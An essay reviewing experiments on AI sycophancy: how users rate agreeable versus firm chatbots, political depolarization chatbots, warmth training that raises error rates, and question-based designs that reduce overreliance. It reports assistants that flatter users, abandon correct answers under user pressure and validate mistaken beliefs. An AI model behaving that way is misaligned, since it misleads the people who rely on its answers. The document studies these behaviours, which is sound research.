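These are large gaps on a five-point scale, but the objective assistant's ratings were still mildly favourable. It averaged 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, where 3 is neutral and 4 means "agree". The default assistant averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust.

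Ratings of respect fell the most, although the prompt had explicitly asked for respect. The wording of the question may be part of the reason. Participants were asked about the treatment of "my viewpoint", and someone whose viewpoint had just been criticized could reasonably answer no even if the assistant was polite.

Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default on any of the three ratings. Naveed and Fain suggest that the default was already so agreeable that more agreement added nothing. With about 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed a modest advantage for flattery. Still, a company would have gained little approval by making this model more flattering and could have lost some by making it firmer.

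### Opinions and confidence after the discussion

People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, whichever assistant they had. The assistants differed more in what kind of change followed.

| Share of discussions (%) | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion changed at all | 36.1 | 37.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |
| Opinion moved away from neutral | 19.0 | 28.3 | 28.0 | 26.4 |
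| Confidence fell | 13.9 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 |

Of the opinions that changed after a talk with the default assistant, three-quarters became stronger, compared with about half for the objective assistant. Naveed and Fain did not test this difference. They did test the direction of change on the agreement scale, where people who talked to the objective assistant moved 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposal than people who talked to the default. All three statements proposed a change to existing policy. If most participants started out in favour, an assistant that looked for weak points in their reasoning would mostly have argued against the proposals. That would produce this pattern even if the assistant had no bias on plastics or working hours.

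Of the study's results, the one for confidence comes closest to showing that the objective assistant made people think again. The odds of a fall in confidence were about five times as high with it as with the default, with an interval from 1.9 to 13.6. The interval is wide because falls were rare. If the groups were of equal size, confidence fell in about 21 discussions with the objective assistant and about five with the default. The overall comparison of the four assistants narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.056), and average confidence rose by about the same amount in every group. Confidence also fell more often with the hard-sycophantic assistant than with the default, which weakens the case that disagreement caused the falls. Some people may distrust a chatbot that agrees with everything, or the difference may be noise.

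The three proposals have no correct answers, so these falls are not evidence of better judgment. The questionnaire also asked whether the conversation had helped people think more deeply and encouraged them to consider other viewpoints. Those questions are more relevant to judgment than satisfaction is, but Naveed and Fain report results only for respect, trust and satisfaction. They also did not ask whether people would use the assistant again.

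### Feedback on an email

The second study, with 198 new participants, tested disagreement on a more practical task. Each participant wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from their assigned assistant, and revised the draft themselves. The assistants could comment on the drafts but had instructions not to rewrite them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 on the rubric of an English-language exam, without being told which assistant had helped.

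Drafts improved by about 0.3 points on average. The gain was 0.34 with the objective assistant, 0.29 with the default, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic version and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one, and final quality did not differ significantly between them (*p* = 0.959). People revised more after objective feedback, but their scores were not measurably higher. They added 14.7 words on average, compared with 8.9 with the default and 6.7 with the soft-sycophantic assistant, and only the difference from the soft-sycophantic assistant was statistically significant.

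The study left little room for a difference to appear. All the participants lived in the United States, and 64% described their written English as advanced. A complaint about headphones is short, and someone who leaves out the delivery date needs only a reminder. All four assistants also had the same detailed instructions for giving feedback on grammar, clarity and missing requirements, which probably made them behave more alike. The study is better evidence that firmness did not harm simple writing than that it would not help with a difficult essay or a flawed business plan.

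### Disagreement or its delivery

Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between their test results and their user ratings the *accuracy-approval gap*. People gave the lowest ratings to the assistant that best resisted pressure to give wrong answers. Naveed and Fain do not claim that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, and their design couldn't have shown it. They measured accuracy with a simulated user on questions that had an answer key, and approval in policy conversations with real people. In a chat about the four-day week, users would rarely have seen the default assistant's main weakness, giving up correct answers, so they couldn't mark it down for that. A user who says that shorter weeks raise productivity, and is told that this is a good point, can't tell that the assistant would have said much the same about the opposite claim.

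A trial registered as *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, by investigators at Bocconi University, Stanford University and Sciences Po, would close that gap. The investigators plan to have American adults answer 40 multiple-choice questions and see an AI's response to 30 of them. Participants will estimate how likely each response is to be correct, with pay depending on their accuracy, and rate it out of five stars. Some will get questions on mathematics and English usage and others on political and social misperceptions, and the investigators will also vary when people learn the right answers. High ratings for agreeable answers that people thought were probably wrong would indicate a preference for agreement over accuracy, while high ratings for agreeable answers that they wrongly believed would suggest they had failed to notice the error. Naveed and Fain's results are compatible with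 either explanation.

The design also doesn't separate the effects of disagreement from those of other changes, because the objective prompt changed at least four things at once. If the assistant followed its instructions, it disagreed more, praised less, wrote more briefly and admitted doubt more readily than the default. Any of these could lower satisfaction ratings. An answer that begins "I am not certain, but" may lose some trust even when the uncertainty is justified, and a short reply may seem curt. To find out which change mattered, researchers would have to give some people a warm assistant that disagrees and others a cool one that agrees, as several experiments on tone have done.

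Developers may also struggle to change an assistant's manner without changing the substance of its answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a test in which models answered each question twice, once on its own and once after a user had offered a wrong answer, so any extra errors must have come from the user's remark. The paper reports that warmth training can increase these errors, which suggests that retraining the objective assistant to be friendlier might make it less firm. A prompt that asks for both warmth and accuracy might avoid the problem, but Naveed and Fain did not try one.

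### Gun control, abortion and healthcare

Rathje's group tested a more openly contrary chatbot on subjects where people have firmer opinions. Hedrih (2026) describes the three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. A control group discussed owning dogs and cats. Everyone else discussed gun control with an unprompted chatbot, one that affirmed their perspective, or a "disagreeable" one that questioned their beliefs and tried to open them to other perspectives. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, added Claude and Gemini and had some chatbots supply facts while others only validated or only disagreed. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly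 balanced.

Iyer reports that talking to the disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 percentage points less extreme than in the control group and also lowered certainty. The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. These shifts are small, but they followed a single short conversation about some of the most entrenched disputes in American politics. As of January 2026, the work was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Summarizing it later in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) say only that explicitly prompted chatbots "sometimes" shift attitudes.

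*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to interact with them. They also saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. The second judgment is more troubling because the sycophantic chatbots presented one-sided facts, so people were missing a real bias. They may have been partly right about the disagreeable chatbots, which were instructed to dispute whatever the user believed. People seem to notice a slanted account much more readily when it slants against them.

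This could explain part of the fall in trust that Naveed and Fain observed. A user who takes disagreement as a sign of bias will think an assistant is biased even when it has good reasons to disagree. This also makes trust ratings a poor guide to whether an assistant deserves trust, at least on political questions.

In the third experiment, the sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but the two did not differ when neither did. An assistant that only objects may therefore lose the enjoyment people get from validation without moderating their views. One that brings up facts they have neglected has a better chance of changing their opinions. But Rathje and colleagues measured only how far attitudes moved and had no standard for where they should end up.

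### Whether sycophancy always does harm

Conlon and Schwardmann had a standard for judging decisions in some of their tasks, and their results are much more favorable to the ordinary agreeable assistant. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision problems that economists commonly use, such as how to invest a sum of money, what to forecast for the stock market, or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. They were then randomly assigned to make the final choice alone, after a chat with an ordinary AI model, or after a chat with one prompted to be more sycophantic.

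The ordinary model was sycophantic. It raised 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and it flattered people in all 30 tasks. Yet chatting with it drew people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the model helped because, while leaning towards the user, it still brought up enough facts and counter-arguments. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chats would push people further apart.

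The version prompted to flatter drew people together less, though it did not push them further apart than no chat did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary model, and were slightly less willing to use it again. That agrees with Naveed and Fain's finding that extra flattery won no extra approval, and it weakens the fear that market pressure will inevitably make assistants more agreeable. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found a similar limit when people judged replies with five levels of validation. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell.

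None of this shows that a default assistant is as good as a firmer one, because Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a disagreeing chatbot. An assistant like Naveed and Fain's objective version might have raised accuracy further, or might have irritated people into ignoring good advice. Their participants also had little personal investment in most of the problems, such as dividing money with a stranger, and so had less to defend than someone who has just fallen out with a friend.

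Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are testing whether some sycophancy can be useful. LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy* that they doubt the common assumption that it always does harm. Raux compares an AI adviser to a friend, whose kindness can make advice easier to accept, although a softened message may not get through. The group separates *numerical* sycophancy, in which the model shifts its answer towards the user's belief, from *verbal* sycophancy, which is flattery, reassurance and tone. Suppose a man expects his house to sell for 500,000 dollars but the evidence points to 400,000. A numerically sycophantic assistant might tell him 450,000 in a flat tone, while a verbally sycophantic one might praise his feel for the market and then tell him 400,000.

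The project's three stages measure, in order, both kinds of sycophancy in leading models, how far people's opinions shift when they use assistants with different levels of each, and the quality of people's decisions. The researchers treat the person and the AI as separate factors. They ask people how confident they are at the start and how far they recognise the model's sycophancy, and they adjust how numerically and verbally sycophantic the AI's answers are. LaMontagne describes the experiment as still under way, so the benefits remain a hypothesis.

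Part of the dispute is about definitions. If the man gets the right figure along with some encouragement, the assistant has not agreed with anything false, and many critics of sycophancy would object only to the empty compliment. The harder question is whether the encouragement changes how much weight he gives the figure. The group expects this to depend on the person. A new employee who lacks confidence might do better with a reassuring assistant, and an experienced manager with one that leaves out the reassurance. Someone who already relies too heavily on AI might be worse off with reassurance. Even for the new employee, a reassuring tone would be safe only if the figures stayed the same, because beginners are least able to notice when an answer has changed.

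## Whether a gentler manner makes disagreement acceptable

A reassuring tone may make a disappointing house price easier to accept, but it is less clear that manner helps when an assistant argues against a firmly held belief. Naveed and Fain's "objective" assistant, which scored poorly for respect, had no instruction to acknowledge the user's view first. Psychologists who study disagreement between people treat such acknowledgement as part of *conversational receptiveness*, a style of disagreeing in which speakers hedge, recognise the other view and avoid flat negation. *Active listening* adds signs of interest, such as paraphrases and questions.

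### Three ways to oppose a political opinion

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Hruschka and Appel tested a chatbot that had both habits and challenged people's most extreme political views. They ran two preregistered experiments in early 2025 with 1,035 adults in the United States. The first sample consisted of Democrats and Republicans, and the second roughly matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity.

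Participants rated their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, each on an 11-point scale. The researchers then asked each person to write at least three sentences about the subject on which their view was furthest from the middle. Those sentences began a chat with GPT-4o-mini, in which participants had to send at least six messages. They knew they were talking to an AI. Every political chatbot argued against the participant's position, and the researchers used different system prompts to vary how it argued.

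Suppose, to invent an example, that someone writes that the government must balance its budget every year. The blunt chatbot might answer, "That is wrong, because a balanced budget every year would force deep cuts in a recession." The receptive chatbot might say, "I understand the worry about debt, and some spending may well be wasteful, but a balanced budget every year could force deep cuts in a recession." The receptive chatbot with active listening (the "listening chatbot") might say, "I understand the worry about debt, though a balanced budget could force deep cuts in a recession. Which services would you cut then?" A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

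The table gives the listening chatbot's effects as Cohen's *d*, pooled over the two experiments.

| Outcome | Compared with the firefighter chat | Compared with the blunt chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme opinion on the issue | 0.27 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Warmer feelings towards opponents, 0 to 100 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Better view of opponents' character | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Willingness to talk to a human opponent | not compared | 0.29 |
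| Willingness to talk to the chatbot again | not compared | 1.35 |

The chatbot's manner made no measurable difference to opinions. The blunt chatbot reduced *issue polarization*, the distance between a person's answer and the middle of the scale, as much as the listening one did (*d* = 0.28 against the control group). Both effects were about 0.3 points, out of a maximum possible distance of 5. In the first experiment alone, the groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.236).

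Average extremity fell by 0.55 points in one experiment and 0.63 in the other, more than the chatbots' arguments can account for, so the control group, who talked about firefighters, must have softened too. The researchers had selected each person's most extreme answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, whatever happens in between. Without a control group, the chatbots would have looked about twice as persuasive as they were.

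Manner did matter for *affective polarization*, or dislike of the other side. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards a person who would disagree with them on their chosen issue, and how selfish, mean or intelligent such a person would be. Warmth ratings were higher after the listening chatbot than after the other two chats, and the gap was larger for the blunt chatbot than for the firefighter chat, so the blunt chatbot apparently made people colder. Hruschka and Appel therefore warn that unreceptive chatbots could increase polarization. However, the character ratings were about the same after the blunt chatbot as after the firefighter chat.

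The receptive chatbot, which appeared only in the first experiment, did better than the blunt one on warmth (*d* = 0.55) and character (*d* = 0.33), but no better than the firefighter chat. Politeness seems to have prevented some harm, while the version that also asked questions did some good. Hruschka and Appel saw no clear difference between the two gentle versions and dropped the receptive one from the second experiment, so they cannot establish that the questions caused the extra benefit. The changes were also small in absolute terms. On a 100-point scale, average warmth towards opponents rose from 37 to 38 in the first experiment and from 39 to 41 in the second.

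The listening chatbot also raised intellectual humility (*d* = 0.26), which the researchers measured with statements about the participant's own stance, such as being open to information that might change it. Participants with higher humility tended to soften their opinions more, but the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.18). People who were humble before the chat were no more open to the counterarguments than others.

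### How people felt about the chatbot that opposed them

The largest effect by far was on willingness to talk to the same chatbot again, which was 1.35 standard deviations higher for the listening version than for the blunt one. Participants in the second experiment also rated the mutual warmth and connection they felt in the chat. Based on the published coefficients, the average rating was about 3.3 out of 7 for the blunt chatbot and about 5.4 for both the listening chatbot and the one that talked about firefighters. A chatbot could therefore argue against someone's most extreme political view and leave them feeling as warmly about the conversation as they would after small talk.

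That is the best evidence so far that people can enjoy talking to an assistant that disagrees with them, but the comparison favored the gentle chatbot because the other was instructed to use wording that signals a closed mind. Few companies would release a chatbot like that. The experiments included no chatbot with an ordinary manner and none that agreed with users, so they do not show how many users would leave a receptive chatbot that disagrees for one that flatters them. Hruschka and Appel also did not ask about trust, and they took every measurement straight after the chat.

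Participants copied the listening chatbot's manner while talking to it, writing more receptively than people who faced the blunt one (*d* = 0.61). But when the researchers then asked them to reply to another participant's opinion on a different subject, the groups wrote no differently. People said they were more willing to talk to a human opponent, but the researchers found no evidence that they would have been better at it.

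### Compliments

Receptive speakers acknowledge a view without calling it a good one, but chatbots often praise the user as well. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) tested how this praise affects trust. In the study, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot for an average of just under six minutes. Each chatbot gave a neutral overview of benefits and concerns, then asked for the participant's opinion. Half of the chatbots shifted to that opinion and argued for it, while the other half kept presenting both sides. Within each half, some chatbots had instructions to praise and encourage the participant, with phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", and the others kept a neutral, professional tone.

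Participants then rated the chatbot's *authenticity* on a seven-point scale, based on how far its messages seemed artificial, insincere or designed to please. Higher scores mean the messages seemed more genuine.

| Tone | Came round to the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found the complimentary chatbot less genuine when it changed its position to agree with them, but found the neutral one more genuine. This interaction between tone and stance was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033) but small. Sun and Wang estimated the effect on trust only indirectly, from these impressions, and concluded that changing sides lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised it in the neutral one. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness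 and praise and the neutral ones 4.81.

Praise seems easier to believe from a chatbot that does not also adopt the user's view. The complimentary chatbot that kept presenting both sides was close to the best of the four on authenticity, and 13 participants said they liked that a chatbot had recognised their view and then given them others to consider. But 26 people who used the complimentary chatbot that adopted their view made sceptical comments, and one compared it to a "yes man".

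The experiment supports only a modest version of this advice. Although the chatbot that stayed balanced never told people they were wrong, they felt more irritated and more inclined to look for flaws than with the chatbot that came to agree with them (2.75 against 2.09). Complimentary chatbots did not provoke significantly less of this resistance than neutral ones. Praise can also contradict the correction it surrounds, as when a chatbot tells someone they are absolutely right and then explains why they are wrong. Acknowledging a worry or a good reason avoids this, because a person can have a good reason for a mistaken conclusion.

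The neutral chatbot that agreed is a larger problem. One man who used it noticed the agreement and attributed it to the quality of his points. The same mistake would make the assistant that quotes 450,000 dollars for the house in a flat tone more convincing. If a company responded to complaints about flattery by removing the compliments but not the tendency to agree, its assistant might be just as sycophantic and more convincing.

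### Whether it helps that the opponent is a machine

An AI may have one advantage over a person when arguing against a user. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,116 people who read a message opposing their view on a divisive subject. Everyone in a study read the same text, but some believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from a human.

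Readers judged a message about universal healthcare less biased if they thought ChatGPT had written it than if they thought another participant had (4.14 against 4.64). The gap was wider when the supposed human was an expert on the subject (4.21 against 5.06). Readers also thought the AI was more informative than the expert and less intent on persuading them. In the other two studies, the human source was a social media influencer writing about vaccination or an advocacy group writing about gun control. Readers were more receptive to the message and more willing to share it if they thought it came from an AI. Those who attributed the gun-control message to an AI also felt slightly warmer towards the other side (40.5 against 36.0 on a 100-point scale).

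This looks like the reverse of the result in Cheng and colleagues' scenarios, where people trusted advice about a quarrel more when they believed a human had written it. Perhaps people want a personal adviser to understand them and a political opponent to have nothing to gain. Many readers also already distrust influencers and advocacy groups, although the comparison with an expert is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

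Participants in the political chats run by Rathje and colleagues saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding, because Lu's group compared an AI that opposes the reader with a person who does the same, while Rathje's group compared an AI that opposes the user with one that agrees. An opposing AI can seem fairer than a human opponent and still seem less fair than an AI that takes the user's side. A single message also gives readers little chance to notice persistent disagreement. A chatbot that objects to everything over ten rounds may begin to seem as though it wants something.

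The readers' assumption could also be wrong, because although an AI has no career or party membership, whoever writes its system prompt may have both. If people are less guarded because they are arguing with a machine, a campaign could use that as easily as a teacher could.

### Debate against discussion

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared two manners of arguing over a longer exchange. They asked Democrats and Republicans to imagine a party at which an outspoken acquaintance makes a provocative remark about a disputed subject, such as postal voting, and to take the opposite side. In the *debate* version, the chatbot, running on GPT-5.1, opened with phrases like "No offense, but" and kept trying to win. In the *discussion* version, it asked for help seeing what it was missing and looked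 for common ground, without necessarily giving way. Of the 527 participants, 469 talked to the chatbot and 58 wrote an essay alone.

Some participants argued for their real views against the chatbot, and their opinions moved further towards the other side than those of people who wrote an essay defending their own view (*d* = 0.43). They also became less inclined to rate their own side above the other, although the difference from the essay writers narrowly missed significance (*d* = 0.33, *p* = 0.058). The gap between people's views of the two sides narrowed by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and 0.27 after a discussion, which was not a significant difference.

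This agrees with Hruschka and Appel on opinions, where blunt arguments worked as well as gentle ones, but not on feelings towards opponents, where their blunt chatbot did worse. Zhu's group may have had too few participants to detect a difference. If the conditions were of similar size, each manner had about 117 people whom the chatbot opposed, and a comparison of that size would often miss an effect below about *d* = 0.37. The adversarial chatbot was also milder than a deliberately closed-minded one, and both versions finished by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments. The party scene may have mattered too, because someone who has agreed to be a sparring partner expects objections. That would fit Cai and colleagues' demand for consent and clear framing before any antagonism.

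Other participants had to argue against their own beliefs while the chatbot defended those beliefs. Among these participants, the gentler discussion narrowed the gap in feelings between the two sides more than debate did (*d* = 0.26) and left people reporting more understanding of the other side's perspective (*d* = 0.27). They had the harder task of inventing arguments for a position they rejected, and a fluent opponent trying to win the argument for their own beliefs probably gave them little reason to rethink.

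The benefits for people whom the chatbot opposed did not carry over to another subject. When 350 participants returned two weeks later for a new one, the gap in warmth between their own side and the other was no smaller than before the first chat among those who had defended their own views. The questions now concerned different opponents, so the improvement might have lasted for the original issue. Zhu and colleagues measured mental effort, which was high (7.0 out of 9 with the chatbot, 6.4 for the essays), but did not report whether people enjoyed the exchange or would have taken part without pay.

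### Preparing for a talk with a person

Whether disagreement from a chatbot is useful practice depends on what people do when they next meet a human who disagrees. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot always opposed the student's view, always reinforced it, or gave one argument for each side. The students then discussed the same question by text with a research assistant, who disagreed from a script and gradually moved towards a consensus.

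The opposing chatbot disagreed politely, saying "I understand, but I disagree" and then giving a reason. After the chat, 59% of the people who had talked to it changed their stated position, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the reinforcing one. The difference from the balanced chatbot was significant. Song and colleagues report the difference from the reinforcing chatbot as significant in their summary table but not in their text. Their test gives a *p* of about 0.056 for this difference, just over the usual threshold of 0.05.

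Participants trusted the opposing chatbot least despite its courtesy, rating it 4.56 out of 7 on average, against 5.49 for the balanced chatbot and 5.17 for the reinforcing one. Yet several people in the opposing group praised its logic and said it had made them reconsider. Two complained that it had changed its position, which made it seem unreliable. It had been instructed to disagree with whatever the user said, so if it persuaded someone, it would then argue for the view they had just abandoned. Three others called it pushy or rigid. An assistant that disagreed for its own reasons could concede a good point and keep its position on the rest.

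In the later discussion with another person, people who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot agreed explicitly in 49% of their replies, compared with 31% for people who had talked to the opposing one. Open disagreement was rare in every group, at 11% to 14%, so talking to the opposing chatbot did not make people argumentative. Song and colleagues counted each reply as a separate observation, although the same person gave several, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. It is also unclear which group behaved better, because readily agreeing with a stranger can keep a conversation friendly but can also leave the stranger's argument unexamined.

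### Training for warmth and for firmness

These experiments used prompts to set a chatbot's manner for a few minutes, but companies that want a warm assistant for millions of users tend to train it to be warm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* suggests that this training affects more than manner. Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had a model rewrite chatbots' replies from real conversations to make them warmer, then trained five models on the results, ranging from a small open model to GPT-4o. An early version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the rewriting instructions, which were to preserve every fact while adding empathy, reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The instructions did not call for agreement with false claims.

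The researchers then asked each original model and its warm version questions with known answers. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task, and the warm versions were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 8.6 points on medical questions, 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. All but the smallest model performed about as well as before on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had mostly changed what the models said in conversation, much as a sycophantic prompt does.

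A summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but one trained to be warm might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". Conversational receptiveness also relies on hedging. This is usually honest when discussing the budget deficit, because the matter is uncertain, but the same gentle hedging about a medical myth is misleading.

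The Oxford group's explanation is that warmth and accommodation tend to appear together in the human writing models learn from, because people often soften or avoid the truth to preserve a relationship. To check whether training of any kind would have had the same effect, they rewrote the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and trained three of the models on those. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

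*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) objects that the loss may still come from the training conversations, and calls for a version trained on the same data with no change of tone. The cold versions only partly answer this objection. Warm rewriting does worse than cold rewriting of the same material, but a cold style might itself improve accuracy and so hide a loss caused by the data. The paper also proposes assigning tone by subject, making a model direct or firm in some areas and warm in others. That could help with a question about tax law, but a frightened person who asks whether coughing will save their father needs a reply that is both firm and warm. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, work on the training data instead. They pair disagreeable user messages with warm replies that calm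 the exchange, to test whether the harm comes from empathy itself or from how developers build the examples.

Making a model firmer can also make it colder. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, scores sycophancy and coldness separately. The user deserves some resistance in 390 scenarios and support in 110. Without special instructions, the eight models tested failed between 26% and 64% of the scenarios that called for resistance, but were seldom cold. A prompt that stressed facts made every model less sycophantic, but it also made the models withhold support from people who deserved it. About half of these new failures were severe. Almost all the sycophantic lapses came after the first reply, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed them.

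Whether developers can train a chatbot to be both warm and firm is still an open question. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot managed something like this, changing opinions as much as their blunt chatbot did. But its prompt told it which side to take, so it never had to decide whether the user was right, and nobody checked its claims. A proper test would give a warm model and a plain one the same wrong beliefs to correct and the same sound beliefs to leave alone, count both kinds of error, and ask people with a real stake in the answers how the replies felt.

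### Whether moving to the middle is better judgment

Most of the experiments with political opponents count a person as depolarized when their opinion moves towards the other side or the centre, but such a move can be for better or worse. If a chatbot moves two people at opposite ends of a scale one point inwards, then on any question where one end is nearer the truth, one person's opinion becomes more accurate and the other's less. The chatbots in these experiments opposed both sides in the same way by design.

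There is still a case for moderation. People at opposite extremes cannot both be right, and someone who doesn't know which of them is could reduce the worst errors by moving both toward the middle. Very strong opinions on complicated policies may also reflect more certainty than the evidence allows. Hruschka and Appel argue instead that supporters of rival parties can cooperate more easily on a budget if neither side sees it in black and white. They exclude positions that conflict with democratic constitutions, such as racist ones, and warn that a depolarizing chatbot could persuade people to see merit in the views of those who oppress a minority. Their argument is about how citizens should live together, so it can be sound even if nobody's views become more accurate.

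Less hostility does not guarantee other democratic virtues either. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people the chatbot opposed ended up slightly less supportive of democratic norms than people who had written essays (*d* = 0.35), although 44% of all participants started at the top of that scale, so their scores could not rise.

Improved judgment may be easier to detect in people's feelings towards opponents than in their opinions on policy, because part of the hostility rests on beliefs about what the other side thinks, and polls can check those beliefs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some of the softening they saw came from correcting such stereotypes, but they did not measure this. An experiment could ask Democrats what share of Republicans want to end postal voting, and Republicans the equivalent question about Democrats, before and after an argument with a chatbot. If the guesses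 moved closer to the polls, the chatbot would have made people better informed about their opponents as well as less hostile to them.

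## Assistants that ask questions instead of giving verdicts

In the quarrel over the birthday dinner, the questioning assistant asked whether the friend had ever heard why she was left out. This was still pushback, but the assistant didn't say who was wrong, so the woman had to find any fault herself. People who favour this design hope that users will more readily accept a conclusion they reach on their own, and learn more from it. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as spotting bad logic, choosing a meal for someone with diabetes or telling real news from fake, so these studies can measure judgment in a way the political chats could not.

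### A bad argument, told and asked

In the founding experiment, reported in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) at the MIT Media Lab had 204 people judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. One group had no help, another read an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, and a third saw the relevant information turned into a question. The AI was always correct.

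Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for software designers, reproduces an item that appears to come from the experiment. In the item, the argument is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because Britain repealed its Equality Bill of 2010. The AI asks whether one bill's failure to produce equality of opportunity means that other government actions could not produce it. An invented example of an explanation with the same content is "This argument is invalid, because the failure of one bill does not show that every other measure would fail." Both versions point to the same gap between reason and conclusion, but the explanation also gives the verdict, while the question leaves that short last step to the reader.

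People who saw the questions recognised flawed statements significantly more often than people who had no help, and more often than people who read the explanations. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that the questions made people keener to check other sources before making up their minds. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you*, a magazine's retelling, gives figures for one item, which argued that violent video games cause aggression because one player had stabbed another after losing a game. Half the participants accepted the logic when they read the statement. When the AI asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays will be aggressive, 70% spotted the hasty generalisation. This 20-point gain is weak evidence of how much better questions work than explanations, because it comes from a single item and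 the magazine seems to compare the question with the bare statement.

Danry and colleagues claim the gain only for flawed statements, but discernment also requires accepting sound ones. Someone who meets a probing question after every argument could become suspicious of all of them, and would then catch more bad arguments but also reject good ones. The questions were also strong hints, because an AI that has already located the flaw and asks about that exact spot reveals most of the answer. A chatbot that isn't always right would sometimes ask leading questions about sound arguments.

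The Equality Bill item also falsely assumes that Britain repealed the law, and the AI's question doesn't address this. The Equality Act 2010 is still in force. A reader who answered the question correctly would have rejected the inference but might still have believed the false premise. This doesn't count against the experiment's result, since it was designed to test logic. However, a chatbot in ordinary use would have to question facts as well as inferences.

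### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied a related problem called *overreliance*, in which people often accept an AI adviser's suggestion even when it is wrong. Explanations do not reliably prevent this. The researchers suspected that people seldom read each explanation closely and instead form a general habit of following the AI or not. They borrowed a technique from medicine called *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts people as they make a decision so that they reason it through instead of going with their first impression.

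One study tested three ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people making decisions about the nutrition of meals. In the first, participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. In the second, they had to wait for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked for it. Participants in these groups followed wrong advice less often than those who got the AI's recommendation and explanation straight away.

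The designs that reduced overreliance the most received the worst ratings from users. Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure *need for cognition*, the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking, and found that people who scored high benefited more from the designs. Chatbots built to make people think may therefore help least the users who most need the interruption.

Their result resembles the gap between accuracy and approval that Naveed and Fain found with their firm assistant. But a waiting period doesn't dispute anything, so contradiction can't explain the poor ratings, and apparently the effort alone put people off.

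### Questions about two plates of food

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared AI-generated questions with five other ways of supporting a decision. In each of 20 rounds, the 108 participants, none with medical expertise in diabetes, looked at photographs of two meals and chose the better one for keeping the blood sugar of someone with type 2 diabetes stable. They chose first alone, then after seeing the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of the six supports, such as a written explanation, the AI's confidence level or a set of questions. Eighteen people used each support.

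The AI was wrong in 486 of the 2,160 decisions (22.5%). In 203 of those 486, the participant had first chosen correctly, but in 94 of the 203 (46%) they switched to the wrong meal after the AI disagreed.

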